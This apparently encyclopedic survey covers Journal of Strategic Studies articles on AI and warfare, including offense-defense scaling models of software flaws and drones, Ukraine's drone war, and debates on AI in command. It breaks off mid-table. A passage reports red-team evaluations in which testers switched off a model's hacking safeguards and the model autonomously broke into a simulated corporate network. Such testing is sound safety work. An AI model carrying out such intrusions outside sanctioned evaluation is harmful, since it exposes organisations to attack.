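# The Journal of Strategic Studies on AI and Military Power

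## The journal and its writers on AI

The Journal of Strategic Studies is a peer-reviewed journal about war and strategy. Strategic studies examines how governments and armed groups use or threaten military force for political ends. A typical question is why some naval blockades lead governments to negotiate and others don't. The publisher Frank Cass founded the journal in 1978, with the historian John Gooch of the University of Leeds as its first editor. Routledge, an imprint of Taylor & Francis, now publishes it. Thomas Mahnken and Joe Maiolo were its editors when it entered its fortieth year, according to *40th Anniversary of The Journal of Strategic Studies*, an event notice from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA). Mahnken was president of CSBA, a defense think tank in Washington, and Maiolo was a professor of international history at King's College London.

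The pairing suits a journal that mixes history, theory and current policy. On one day in May 2026, it published a piece on China's ballistic missile defense and another on the social scientists who helped make the CIA, according to Researcher.Life, an index of journal contents. Several contributors also take a historical approach to AI, comparing it with earlier technologies that enthusiasts expected to transform war.

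Editors at the Journal of Strategic Studies read each submission first and send the research articles they like to two or more independent referees. Authors and referees do not learn each other's names. Special issues get a lighter check, from the editors and a single expert who referees every item in the issue. That matters here, because a good part of the journal's work on AI came out in two special issues, in 2019 and 2021. (The single-referee rule is the current one. At least one author in the 2021 issue thanks several anonymous reviewers, so practice may have been stricter then.)

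### The main articles

The journal has carried articles on AI since at least 2016, and most of the prominent ones belong to one of three disputes.

One topic is attack and defense. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, discusses it in general terms, and King's *Robot Wars* (2024) discusses it for drone swarms. A drone swarm is a group of many drones that coordinate their movements with one another. Fifty of them might divide a search area among themselves, then close the gap when one crashes.

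Another disagreement is about how much machines can contribute to command. Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne expected a great deal in *Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), while Hunter and Bowen expect very little in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023).

The last is about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. A state can deter attacks by keeping nuclear missiles on hidden submarines, because it could still retaliate after any first strike. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz asked how deterrence would be affected by lethal autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. An example is a drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar that switches on. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2022),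 James Johnson asked a related question about the use of AI in strategic decisions, including nuclear ones.

| Authors | Year in print | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and Payne | 2016 | What will AI do to strategy? | Even AI built for single tasks will change it |
| Garfinkel and Dafoe | 2019 | Whom does growing investment help? | Often attackers at first, defenders later |
| Horowitz | 2019 | Do autonomous weapons weaken deterrence? | They could, chiefly through speed |
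| Johnson | 2022 | Should machines take strategic decisions? | No, and even AI advice can destabilize |
| Hunter and Bowen | 2024 | Can AI command? | No, it lacks the right kind of reasoning |
| King | 2024 | Will swarms take over the battlefield? | No, enthusiasts overrate them |

### The 2021 issue on defense innovation

All of these articles assume that armed forces can acquire and use AI. The 2021 special issue (volume 44, issue 4) is about whether they can. Its subject is military effectiveness, meaning how well armed forces turn their resources into success in battle. If two armies own the same tanks, the one whose crews train alongside artillery and aircraft will get more out of them.

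The issue grew out of a 2019 workshop run by institutes in Singapore, Norway and Germany. Its seven articles deal with the "fourth industrial revolution", a business label for AI, robotics, 3D printing, quantum computing and similar technologies. Routledge later reissued them as a book.

The opening article, Raska's *The sixth RMA wave* (2021), frames the discussion around revolutions in military affairs (RMAs), which are changes in technology, organization and doctrine large enough to alter how wars are fought. The usual example is the German army of 1940. France had good tanks too, but Germany had grouped its own into fast divisions with radios and air support, and had a doctrine for using them.

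In *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, a symposium paper of December 2021, Michael Raska of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore counts five earlier waves of talk about such a revolution, all of them about information technology. Soviet strategists proposed the idea of a "military-technical revolution" in the early 1980s. American strategists adapted it in the early 1990s, and a more technophile debate followed later in that decade. In the early 2000s the Pentagon tried to put parts of it into practice as "defense transformation". From 2005 critics dominated the debate, as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan went badly in ways that better networks did not fix. Armed forces did improve over these decades, but mostly by fitting digital equipment to the ships, aircraft and vehicles they already had. The promises nearly always exceeded what the technology, organizations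 and budgets could support.

So why should a sixth wave go differently? Raska gives three reasons:

- The United States now faces a rival, China, that can carry out an AI revolution of its own.
- Much of the technology comes from commercial firms, and armed forces adapt it afterwards. It therefore spreads beyond the great powers, to countries such as Singapore, South Korea and Israel. A commentary from RSIS (2021) adds that armed drones and swarms could give smaller militaries advantages of their own.
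- AI reaches into human decisions, and earlier information technology mostly carried messages between the people who made them.

The first two reasons are about who gets the technology and how fast, and both could be true of a technology that changed very little on the battlefield. Only the third is about how wars are fought, and there Raska describes experiments and development programs. He treats the central question, whether AI will bring a fundamental break in warfare, as less important than whether Chinese or Russian advances could cancel out American ones. That priority is sensible for a defense planner, but it leaves little support for the word "revolution". He also lists ways progress could stall, including opponents feeding false data to AI systems and military services having networks that do not connect. An analysis from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University,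 makes a more modest case for the concept of a revolution, as a checklist that can show where AI's military impact is still limited.

In the same issue, an article by Ian Bowers and Sarah Kirchberger on naval warfare in the South China Sea and the Baltic takes the opposite view. They concluded that the new technologies would intensify the old contest between finding ships and hiding them, without changing what it takes to control the sea.

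The country studies are more concrete. In her study of China, Elsa Kania finds that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to equal the US military and then overtake it. PLA writers often compare this to a car passing its rival on the inside of a bend. PLA leaders believe that warfare is moving from an "informatised" form, which depends on networks and data, to an "intelligentised" one, which depends on AI. Kania expects China's route to differ from America's because of differences in strategic culture, organization and the wars each is likely to fight.

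Kania relies mostly on what Chinese officers and military newspapers have written, and is frank about the limits of this evidence. PLA authors use "intelligentised" inconsistently, and some are skeptical. Later research has not got much further than describing intentions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers and found that the PLA intends to use AI to strengthen its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far AI has entered China's forces. Kania's account of what the PLA wants holds up well, but how much of it the PLA has achieved is still unknown.

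Zysk (2020), in *Defence innovation and the 4th industrial revolution in Russia*, describes a Russian government that regards the technological race as a matter of survival but cannot pay for it. In 2012 it created the Advanced Research Foundation, which Russian officials liken to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The foundation's budget was about $50–60 million a year, compared with DARPA's $3.4 billion in 2019. In the defense industry, about 70% of research staff with doctorates were over 60, and fewer than 4% of specialists were under 30. Sanctions after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 cut off Western components.

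Russia did succeed with hypersonic missiles, where it could build on work going back to the 1980s. Zysk finds that it is adding AI piece by piece to its existing nuclear forces, conventional weapons and information operations. Zysk's assessment of the defense industry has held up, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, likewise finds that the industry never really broke with Soviet habits of research.

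### What Australian officers expected of AI

Kania and Zysk look at armed forces from outside, whereas Neads, Farrell and Galbreath (2023) interviewed insiders for *Evolving towards military innovation*. Between August and November 2020, they spoke to 17 serving Australian Army officers and one defense civil servant about AI in command and control, or how commanders plan, direct and supervise operations. Most of this AI did not exist yet, so the interviewees were describing what they expected.

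Neads and his two co-authors wanted to test their theory that armies can change gradually, as officers debate what a new technology is good for and come to agree. The theory adds to the standard view that armies resist change until outside pressure or a few well-protected mavericks force a painful break.

Some officers wanted software to sift data, analyze terrain and link sensors to weapons, while others asked how a commander could trust an algorithm that nobody in the headquarters understood. Both groups kept returning to some two decades of digitization that had gone rather badly. Under a program called LAND 200, the Army had bought Israeli battle-management software and American communications equipment and hoped to make them work together. Limited bandwidth delayed the positions of friendly units on the screen, so the map could mislead its readers. One officer remembered a major exercise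 in 2017 in which the commander insisted on the system, and the staff used it to brief the commander but did the real work without it.

Skeptics expected the same to happen with AI. Enthusiasts blamed the way the Army had bought and introduced its equipment, and some hoped AI would repair the damage. Digital networks had made it easy for senior officers to micromanage, but those officers might delegate again if software made junior units more capable. The Army's early steps were modest. It contracted with Microsoft for a tool that turns spoken radio messages into text, which extends the existing digital network to units that still rely on voice.

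Neads and colleagues see an emerging consensus in the interviews, and therefore evolution without a rupture. The consensus looks weak. Nearly everyone agreed that faster decisions are good, but Army doctrine already held something close to that, and the interviewees disagreed about whether AI could deliver them. The sample is also small, weighted towards lieutenant colonels, and drawn from people involved in innovation, and an Australian Army research scheme helped fund the work. The interviews do establish that officers judge AI by the last computer system they had to use, which forecasts of a revolution tend to leave out.

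This bears on Samuel Zilincik's complaint in the journal a year earlier, in *Technology Is Awesome, but So What?!* (2022), that awe at technology distorts military theory. Psychologists usually describe awe as a response to something vast that does not fit one's existing picture of the world, so a theorist in awe might discard more of that picture than necessary. Raska's five disappointing waves are what one would expect if Zilincik is right. The Australian officers, who had worked with the equipment, showed very little awe, and one general called the idea of a digital revolution in military affairs "fool's gold".

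Still, a theory can be true even if awe explains why people believe it. Someone awestruck by the machine gun in 1900 would have had a better idea of the coming war than most generals. Zilincik's argument is a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting a sixth wave, but we can't predict from it what that evidence will show.

### Time to publication

New evidence is slow to appear in the journal. It received Hunter and Bowen's article on 3 November 2022, accepted it on 24 July 2023 and put it online two weeks later, nine months after submission. The print version followed in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four weeks after the article was submitted. Hunter and Bowen updated their text, since the notes cite a 2023 page about the software company Palantir's AI product for defense, but they had conceived the argument before most people had used a chatbot.

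King waited longer, from submission on 9 March 2023 to publication on 4 March 2024. Readers without a subscription had to wait until July 2025, when the publisher's embargo on the free manuscript ended. The Australian interviews were more than two years old when they appeared online. According to Researcher.Life, an article on Ukraine's drone industry came out on 29 July 2026, in the fifth year of the full-scale war.

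## Whether AI favors attackers or defenders

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Many scholars think it affects how often countries fight, because a government has more reason to strike first if its neighbors could easily invade it. The balance is hard to judge in advance. Before 1914, for example, some generals underestimated how much the machine gun would help defenders.

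Scholars often express the offense-defense balance as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. In their 2019 article, Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this tacitly assumes the ratio holds as spending grows, so that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. If a country can afford a wall along only half its border, attackers will go around it. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border, and the second half is worth far more to the defender than the first half was. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

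Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore replace the ratio with a contest success function, a formula that gives an attacker's expected success from what each side invests. This lets them hold the ratio fixed and see who gains as both sides invest more. In the two cases they model, growth in investment first helps the attacker and later the defender. They call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive" scaling, or OD-scaling.

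They focus on growth because it is easier to forecast than novelty. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), their shorter piece on the subject, uses the example of the dreadnought battleship. The first dreadnought was a new kind of weapon, and new kinds of weapon call for tactics that navies discover by trial and error. The race between Britain and Germany to build more dreadnoughts only changed the numbers. AI will bring some novelties, but much of what it offers is quantity, such as more drones in the air or more software flaws found per day. (The two authors set aside the advantage of moving first, which matters more to Horowitz's argument about machine speed.)

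### A model of software flaws

A zero day is a software flaw that an attacker knows of and the defender does not. The American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, known as Stuxnet, used four of them in Windows. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a system has N flaws, the attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and each side finds its flaws at random. Then:

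Expected zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Here is what happens in a system with 10 flaws when both sides try equally hard:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
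| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws. An attacker who works twice as hard as the defender does better until the defender has found all 10, but then still ends up with nothing. To get a single zero day, the attacker needs 1.25 units of effort against a defender who puts in 2, 5 units against a defender who puts in 8, and 10 units against one who puts in 9.

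The model helps with an older dispute over whether defenders should hunt for flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that they gain little by doing so, because attackers will rarely have found the same ones. That is right when flaws are plentiful and little effort goes into finding them. If a system has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 10, the chance that they share at least one is about 1%. The model supports Rescorla's argument in such cases, but implies that the argument fails once defenders can find most of the flaws.

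### Gaps in the line

The ground-invasion model works similarly. For example, a front might have ten sectors, each with room for one division to fight effectively. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength in a sector to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates whole divisions in a few sectors.

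If each side has two divisions, the defender has a fifth of a division in every sector. Two attacking divisions each lose two-fifths of their strength breaking through, so the equivalent of 1.2 divisions gets past the line. With four divisions on each side, the defense is thicker and only 0.8 gets through, and with five, nothing gets through. The attacker's extra divisions no longer help because there are no weak sectors left for them to attack.

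Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to the Normandy landings of 1944. Allied deception made the German army guard many possible landing sites, so the Allies met a thin defense at the beaches they chose. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended every plausible site, and the Allies would have struggled to use their extra troops because Sword Beach was already congested. With much smaller armies, the Allies might not have landed enough men to achieve anything.

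Four conditions, taken together, are enough to produce OD-scaling:

- **Local defense superiority.** An attack on a point that the defender has fully covered achieves almost nothing.
- **Defensive saturation.** With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- **Gap exploitation.** At some lower level of investment, the attacker probably gets through somewhere.
- **Aggregative success.** Getting through at one point is worth something to the attacker, and failing at every point is worth nothing.

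Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition, because the attacker gains when both sides add missiles. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target. On average, two missiles get through out of 10, and 20 get through out of 100. To reverse the trend, the ship would need so many interceptors around it that they would get in each other's way or destroy one another.

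A swarm of defending drones might do better, because drones can hover, coordinate their positions and take on several attackers in turn. A screen without gaps is therefore conceivable. Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling in this case "plausible but far from certain", and OD-scaling matters less if guns turn out to be the main defense against swarms.

### Slow patching

The model of software flaws is heavily simplified, as its authors acknowledge. It assumes that the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other finds. But if both sides run similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add them all the time, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

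A more serious problem is that the model treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. In practice a company may learn of a flaw, receive a patch and leave it uninstalled for months. Suppose defenders fix only half the flaws they find before an attacker can use them. If there are 10 flaws and both sides invest equally, the attacker now has 1.8 usable flaws when each side invests 2 units, 3.2 at 4 units, 4.8 at 8 and 5 at 10. Some of these are no longer zero days, since the defender knows about them, but the attacker can still use them. Local defense superiority no longer holds, because each increase in investment in finding flaws leaves the attacker with more usable ones.

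### AI and hacking in 2026

In 2019, automated tools still missed flaws that human testers could find. By April 2026, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found and exploited zero days in every major operating system and web browser. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. On an index of about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of trend (likely range 3 to 13 months).

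The advantage of Anthropic's model in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for using the model on defensive work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. This hardly matters for Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, in which better tools and bigger budgets both count as effort. It matters more that Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders first. The evidence from the spring therefore mostly shows defenders raising their effort, while Garfinkel and Dafoe's central prediction is about what happens when both sides raise theirs.

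Curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software for transferring data, offers one hint of where software is on the curve now. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl may be near the right-hand end of the curve, with few flaws left to find, though it could also have flaws that all current AI tools miss. By contrast, Linux kernel developers patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. This suggests that there are still flaws to find, but not whether the developers have found more than half of them, because nobody knows the total. A better guide would be the share of flaws found by attackers that defenders already know about, but attackers don't publish their lists. If the model is right and defenders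 have found half of all flaws, that share should be about half.

Patching increased before attacks did. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record rates of patching and no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

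The details of these attacks fit the version with slow patching much better than the rising half of the curve, where both sides invest more and attackers gain. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The agency's examples are a forgotten access key and an unprotected interface, which an AI agent can find in minutes. Attackers who can get in that way don't need zero days, so their success is little evidence for or against a formula that counts zero days. The NCSC's annual review likewise found that even state-sponsored hackers often relied on flaws for which a patch already existed. The agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws,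 The Record reports.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has a good explanation of why defenders are slower. An attacker's software can detect at once whether an exploit worked. A defender's success is harder to measure, and a bad patch can take down the company's own network, so a human has to approve each step. In its annual review, the NCSC nevertheless expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage", since they own the systems and can change them. An early advantage for attackers and a later one for defenders would look like OD-scaling, but the NCSC bases its expectation on defenders' control of the systems, not on saturation.

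In the most recent test, reported on 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute had planted no route into the network and had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test covered only the attacker's side, but at that price, attackers who obtain a comparable model without safeguards could afford many attempts.

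Overall, the 2026 evidence suggests that AI favors attackers for now, mainly because organizations fix known weaknesses too slowly. It can't show whether attackers' advantage in software has already peaked.

### King's case against the swarm

Garfinkel and Dafoe left open whether drone swarms favor attackers or defenders. King, responding to predictions of an AI revolution like Raska's, argues firmly that they favor defenders. He claims that scholars overrate what autonomous swarms can do, underrate how much swarms depend on other weapons, and wrongly assume that they favor the offense.

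On capability, he cites the early troubles of Google's self-driving cars. Those cars had roads, maps and traffic rules to help them, while a drone over a battlefield faces an enemy trying to fool it.

One of his examples of dependence is the 2008 battle of Sadr City, a district of Baghdad. American drones tracked militia rocket teams, but they worked alongside helicopters, tanks and engineers, who built a concrete wall through the district under fire. The wall drew militia fighters into the open. In Ukraine in 2022, Turkish-made TB2 drones destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the invasion but became much less useful once Russia organized its air defenses. By June, when Ukraine gave up the city of Severodonetsk, artillery was causing most of the deaths.

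King draws on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who held that defense is the stronger form of fighting. Mosul in Iraq is a good modern example. Iraqi forces attacked the city in October 2016 with American aircraft and drones overhead. The Islamic State fighters defending it had nothing comparable, yet the Iraqi forces still needed about nine months to take it. This suggests that being able to watch and strike from the air is not enough to give attackers the advantage.

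These cases support the second and third claims better than the first. In all three battles, people flew the drones by remote control, usually one at a time. The battles are good evidence about such drones, but a swarm that coordinates itself might behave differently, and King had no large swarms of that kind to study.

### Drones in Ukraine, 2025 and 2026

Autonomous drone swarms can no longer be dismissed as mostly fantasy. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that Ukrainian troops now use squads of armed drones that decide among themselves which will attack first and when, and it describes such swarms as a battlefield staple.

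King's doubts about quality have held up better. The swarms are small, and Martins's *The successes and failures of the Ukrainian drone industry* puts the hit rate of Ukrainian-made automatic targeting below 60% against moving or camouflaged targets in conditions such as forest and fog. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says people often talk about swarming with little understanding of what is possible today.

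The strongest reply to King is that drones can depend on other weapons and still determine how everyone else fights. A tank crew that can't move without being seen from above has to plan around drones, whatever else is on the battlefield. The Australian Army Research Centre drew on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, manufacturers and other experts between 2024 and 2026, and found that uncrewed systems have changed fighting at every level, from the individual soldier to strategic command. Kasapoglu, of the Hudson Institute, partly supports King, seeing the main change in the networks that connect robotic weapons to sensors, electronic warfare and human command. Both accounts can be true, but together they give drones a much larger role than they had in Sadr City.

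The war also comes close to the experiment that Garfinkel and Dafoe imagined, because both sides have greatly scaled up drone production. Ukraine set aside a record 775 billion hryvnias (about $18.5 billion) to buy domestically made drones and added 216 billion in July 2025, according to OSW (2025). The state buys the drones from private firms, at prices that Just Security puts between $400 and $400,000. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in the past year and needed many more.

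At the front, this growth has mostly helped the defense. Russian units can hardly move without Ukrainian drones detecting them, and Russia has relied on infantry assaults that bring heavy losses for small gains. King would expect this. It also fits the later part of the invasion model if drones count as coverage, because a thin line of soldiers with enough drones overhead leaves few gaps.

Away from the front, attackers have done better. Russia sends cheap drones every night to overwhelm Ukrainian air defenses. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck Russian bombers parked at airfields. Neither country can fully protect every city and air base, so attackers look for weak points, as in the early part of the curve.

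King agrees with Garfinkel and Dafoe that more drones need not favor the offense. But King expects defenders to have an advantage already, because holding ground has long favored them, while Garfinkel and Dafoe's model makes the advantage depend on the number of drones and allows attackers to gain first. The raids on cities could help distinguish between the two views. If both sides keep adding drones and fewer of the attacking drones get through, saturation would be a natural explanation, and King's argument about holding ground would not explain the change. If the number getting through keeps rising, defending a city against drones has the same problem as defending a ship against missiles.

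## Whether machines can make command decisions

Command is the authority to direct military forces, together with responsibility for the result. It includes at least three tasks that a machine might take over: advising, planning and deciding. If a brigade has to cross a river, an intelligence officer might advise the commander that the enemy has probably mined the northern bridge. Staff officers plan by working out how long each crossing would take and how much fuel it would use. The commander then decides on the southern bridge, although the troops will be under fire for longer there, and has to answer for the losses. Software that compares routes very well might still be unfit to judge how many lives a faster crossing is worth.

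### Ayoub and Payne's forecast

Ayoub and Payne wrote in 2016 that "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task in one kind of setting, would very soon have a profound effect on strategy and upset existing balances of power. Part of their case was that machines might avoid some of the psychological errors human strategists tend to make, such as being too optimistic, going along with the group, and judging the same risk differently depending on how it is described.

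In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, Payne (2015) expected tactical AI to sort intelligence, play the enemy in war games and eventually outfly the best human pilots. Such systems would act too fast for senior officers to supervise, and a machine that waited for permission would lose much of its advantage. Armies that practice mission command tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. Orders to a machine have to specify more. "Hold the bridge" leaves open how many soldiers and civilians may die to hold it, and commanders often discover what they want only as events unfold.

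Payne was much more cautious about strategy. In *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence* (2016), he asked whether machines would be good strategists and answered "yes, but not yet, or any time soon". He thought strategy would need a general AI, able to cope with real-world ambiguity, and that such a system might have a kind of consciousness very different from ours.

Games were an important part of the evidence. Clausewitz had compared war to a game of cards, and in January 2015 a program called Cepheus "solved" a two-player form of poker. Cepheus played against itself until it had a strategy that no opponent could expect to beat by more than a tiny margin. Payne wrongly attributed its success to spotting patterns in opponents' behavior. Bluffing doesn't work against such a strategy, but only because the rules fix which cards exist and which bets are legal. Ayoub and Payne noted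 that the best humans could still win at a less restricted form of the game.

Payne also drew only limited conclusions from AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016. He argued that its surprising moves came from calculation, which suits Go because the game has so few types of move. In *Minds Make Strategy*, Payne (2021) still held that AI could predict events in "toy universes" such as poker but was worse at gauging intentions in strategy. He and his critics therefore disagree more about tactics than about strategy.

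### Hunter and Bowen's reply

In *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen reject AI for tactical and strategic command alike, and they object to machines that assist commanders as well as to machines that replace them. They rely on three premises:

1. War demands abduction, which means inferring the explanation that best accounts for incomplete evidence.
2. Machine learning performs induction, which means inferring a general pattern from observed cases.
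3. Neither form of reasoning can replace the other.

If all three are true, more data and computing power will only produce better induction, and commanders will still lack what they need.

For example, an enemy might have brought fuel trucks forward before each of its last 20 attacks. Tonight the trucks come forward again, so an officer reasoning by induction would expect an attack. But a scout reports that the trucks ride high on their springs, as if empty, and that the enemy's field hospitals have not moved. Neither has happened before. An officer reasoning by abduction would ask what would make all of this unsurprising, and might guess that the trucks are a decoy and that the real attack will come elsewhere. The guess could be wrong (perhaps the trucks have already delivered their fuel), so the officer sends out another patrol.

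Optimists often cite AI's victories over human champions at chess and Go. Other critics had already replied that Go isn't war, but Hunter and Bowen think those critics concede too much when they credit AI with some tactical skill. They think the better objection is to the logic by which the machines choose. They also cite a 2023 match in which a strong amateur beat a leading Go program by slowly surrounding a group of its stones while distracting it with moves elsewhere. Ordinary players would have noticed the threat. This is probably their best evidence from games because it shows a feint working against a machine, although another computer program had found the weakness.

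Hunter and Bowen's argument from undecidability is weaker. *Magic: The Gathering* is a card game in which many cards change the rules. In 2019, Alex Churchill and colleagues showed that players can set up the cards so that the game carries out the steps of any computer program. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no procedure can always determine who will win at *Magic* either. Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle they identify for AI in war, which is much less orderly than a card game.

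But undecidability affects people too. A human champion can't work out the winner of every such game either. Turing's result also rules out only a method that gives the right answer in every possible case. No general has ever had such a method, and one who guessed right nine times out of ten would be exceptional.

Hunter and Bowen's last example is the battle of 73 Easting, where American armored cavalry destroyed a large Iraqi force in February 1991. DARPA then rebuilt the battle as a computer simulation. Even a detailed simulation of one lopsided victory contains little information about an enemy who fights differently. Adding invented battles to the data may not help, since Hunter and Bowen also cite research in which generative models got worse after repeated training on their own output. These are good reasons to distrust the data armies have. But they also imply that better data would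 help, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no amount of data could.

### Can machine learning do more than induction?

Training is inductive in a broad sense, because it adjusts a network until its outputs fit many examples. It doesn't follow that the trained network can only extend patterns. Children also learn to speak from examples, and then come up with explanations nobody has given them.

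Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, defend a view close to Hunter and Bowen's. They argue that large language models produce text from learned associations, and that the results look abductive only because the models were trained on so much written human reasoning. They may be right about what happens inside the models, but for a commander it matters more whether the explanation is correct. If a model correctly identifies the fuel trucks as a decoy, the answer is useful even if the model only imitated abduction. Their more practical worry is that the models don't verify their guesses, so people have to.

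Results from 2026 strongly suggest that the imitation also works in unfamiliar cases. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Finding it took good guesses about where to look, and Hunter and Bowen think machine learning can't produce such guesses.

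ARC-AGI-3 tests this more directly. It places a player in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that when the test came out that month, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Hunter and Bowen were wrong to expect a permanent barrier, at least for puzzles of this kind.

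Still, neither result shows how AI would cope with an enemy who lies. A mathematical problem doesn't change when someone comes close to solving it, and a wrong guess does almost no harm because a proof checker rejects it, so a system can make thousands of them. The environments in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar, but no opponent rewrites their rules in response to the player. In war, the enemy chooses much of the evidence. It may send empty fuel trucks because it knows that the other side's software looks for fuel trucks, and a commander who guesses wrong can lose a battalion for good. The Go program that lost in 2023 was beaten by a single trick, although it was far better than its opponent in ordinary play.

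### Do commanders need abduction?

Some command tasks require abduction, which is inferring the most likely explanation from the available evidence. A commander needs it to work out why the enemy has left a river undefended, but needs only arithmetic and past consumption figures to work out whether a column has enough fuel to reach that river.

Aaron Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, two US Army strategists, agree with Hunter and Bowen in *Military Strategy Magazine* (volume 10, issue 4, 2026). They point out that the historian Lawrence Freedman studied command decisions from the Korean War onwards and found no meaningful pattern, which they consider a fatal problem for systems that depend on patterns. But the decisions historians write books about are unusual. A headquarters also makes hundreds of routine decisions about convoys, ammunition and rest, and those may well have patterns.

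Human abductive reasoning also fails. The deception that helped the Allies land in Normandy led German commanders to infer that the landings were a diversion, so they kept strong forces near Calais for weeks afterwards. Critics would therefore need to show that deception works better on machines than on tired officers, not only that an enemy can deceive machines.

### Trials in military planning

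Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In a Pacific war game on 18 July, the organizers discouraged one team from using the Donovan software at first. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, and even then one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost because of the delay. This is good evidence that people can rely too much on a machine's advice, and it doesn't depend on any theory of abduction.

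The other exercise, on 1 July, is supposed to show a failure of abduction. Student strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the scenario didn't mention, and Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the software couldn't go beyond its data. But the human students missed Taiwan too. The lead facilitator caught the omission, having noticed in earlier classes that students kept leaving Taiwan out after it faded from the news, which is induction. Wilcox and Metcalf also don't report asking Donovan what the students might have overlooked. They call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o was already well behind the best models by the time their article appeared.

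The result from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada is much more favorable to AI. In a 2025 exercise, an AI system and human planners each had to produce courses of action, meaning alternative plans for a commander to choose from. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, give these figures:

| | Time taken | Plans rated viable |
|---|---|---|
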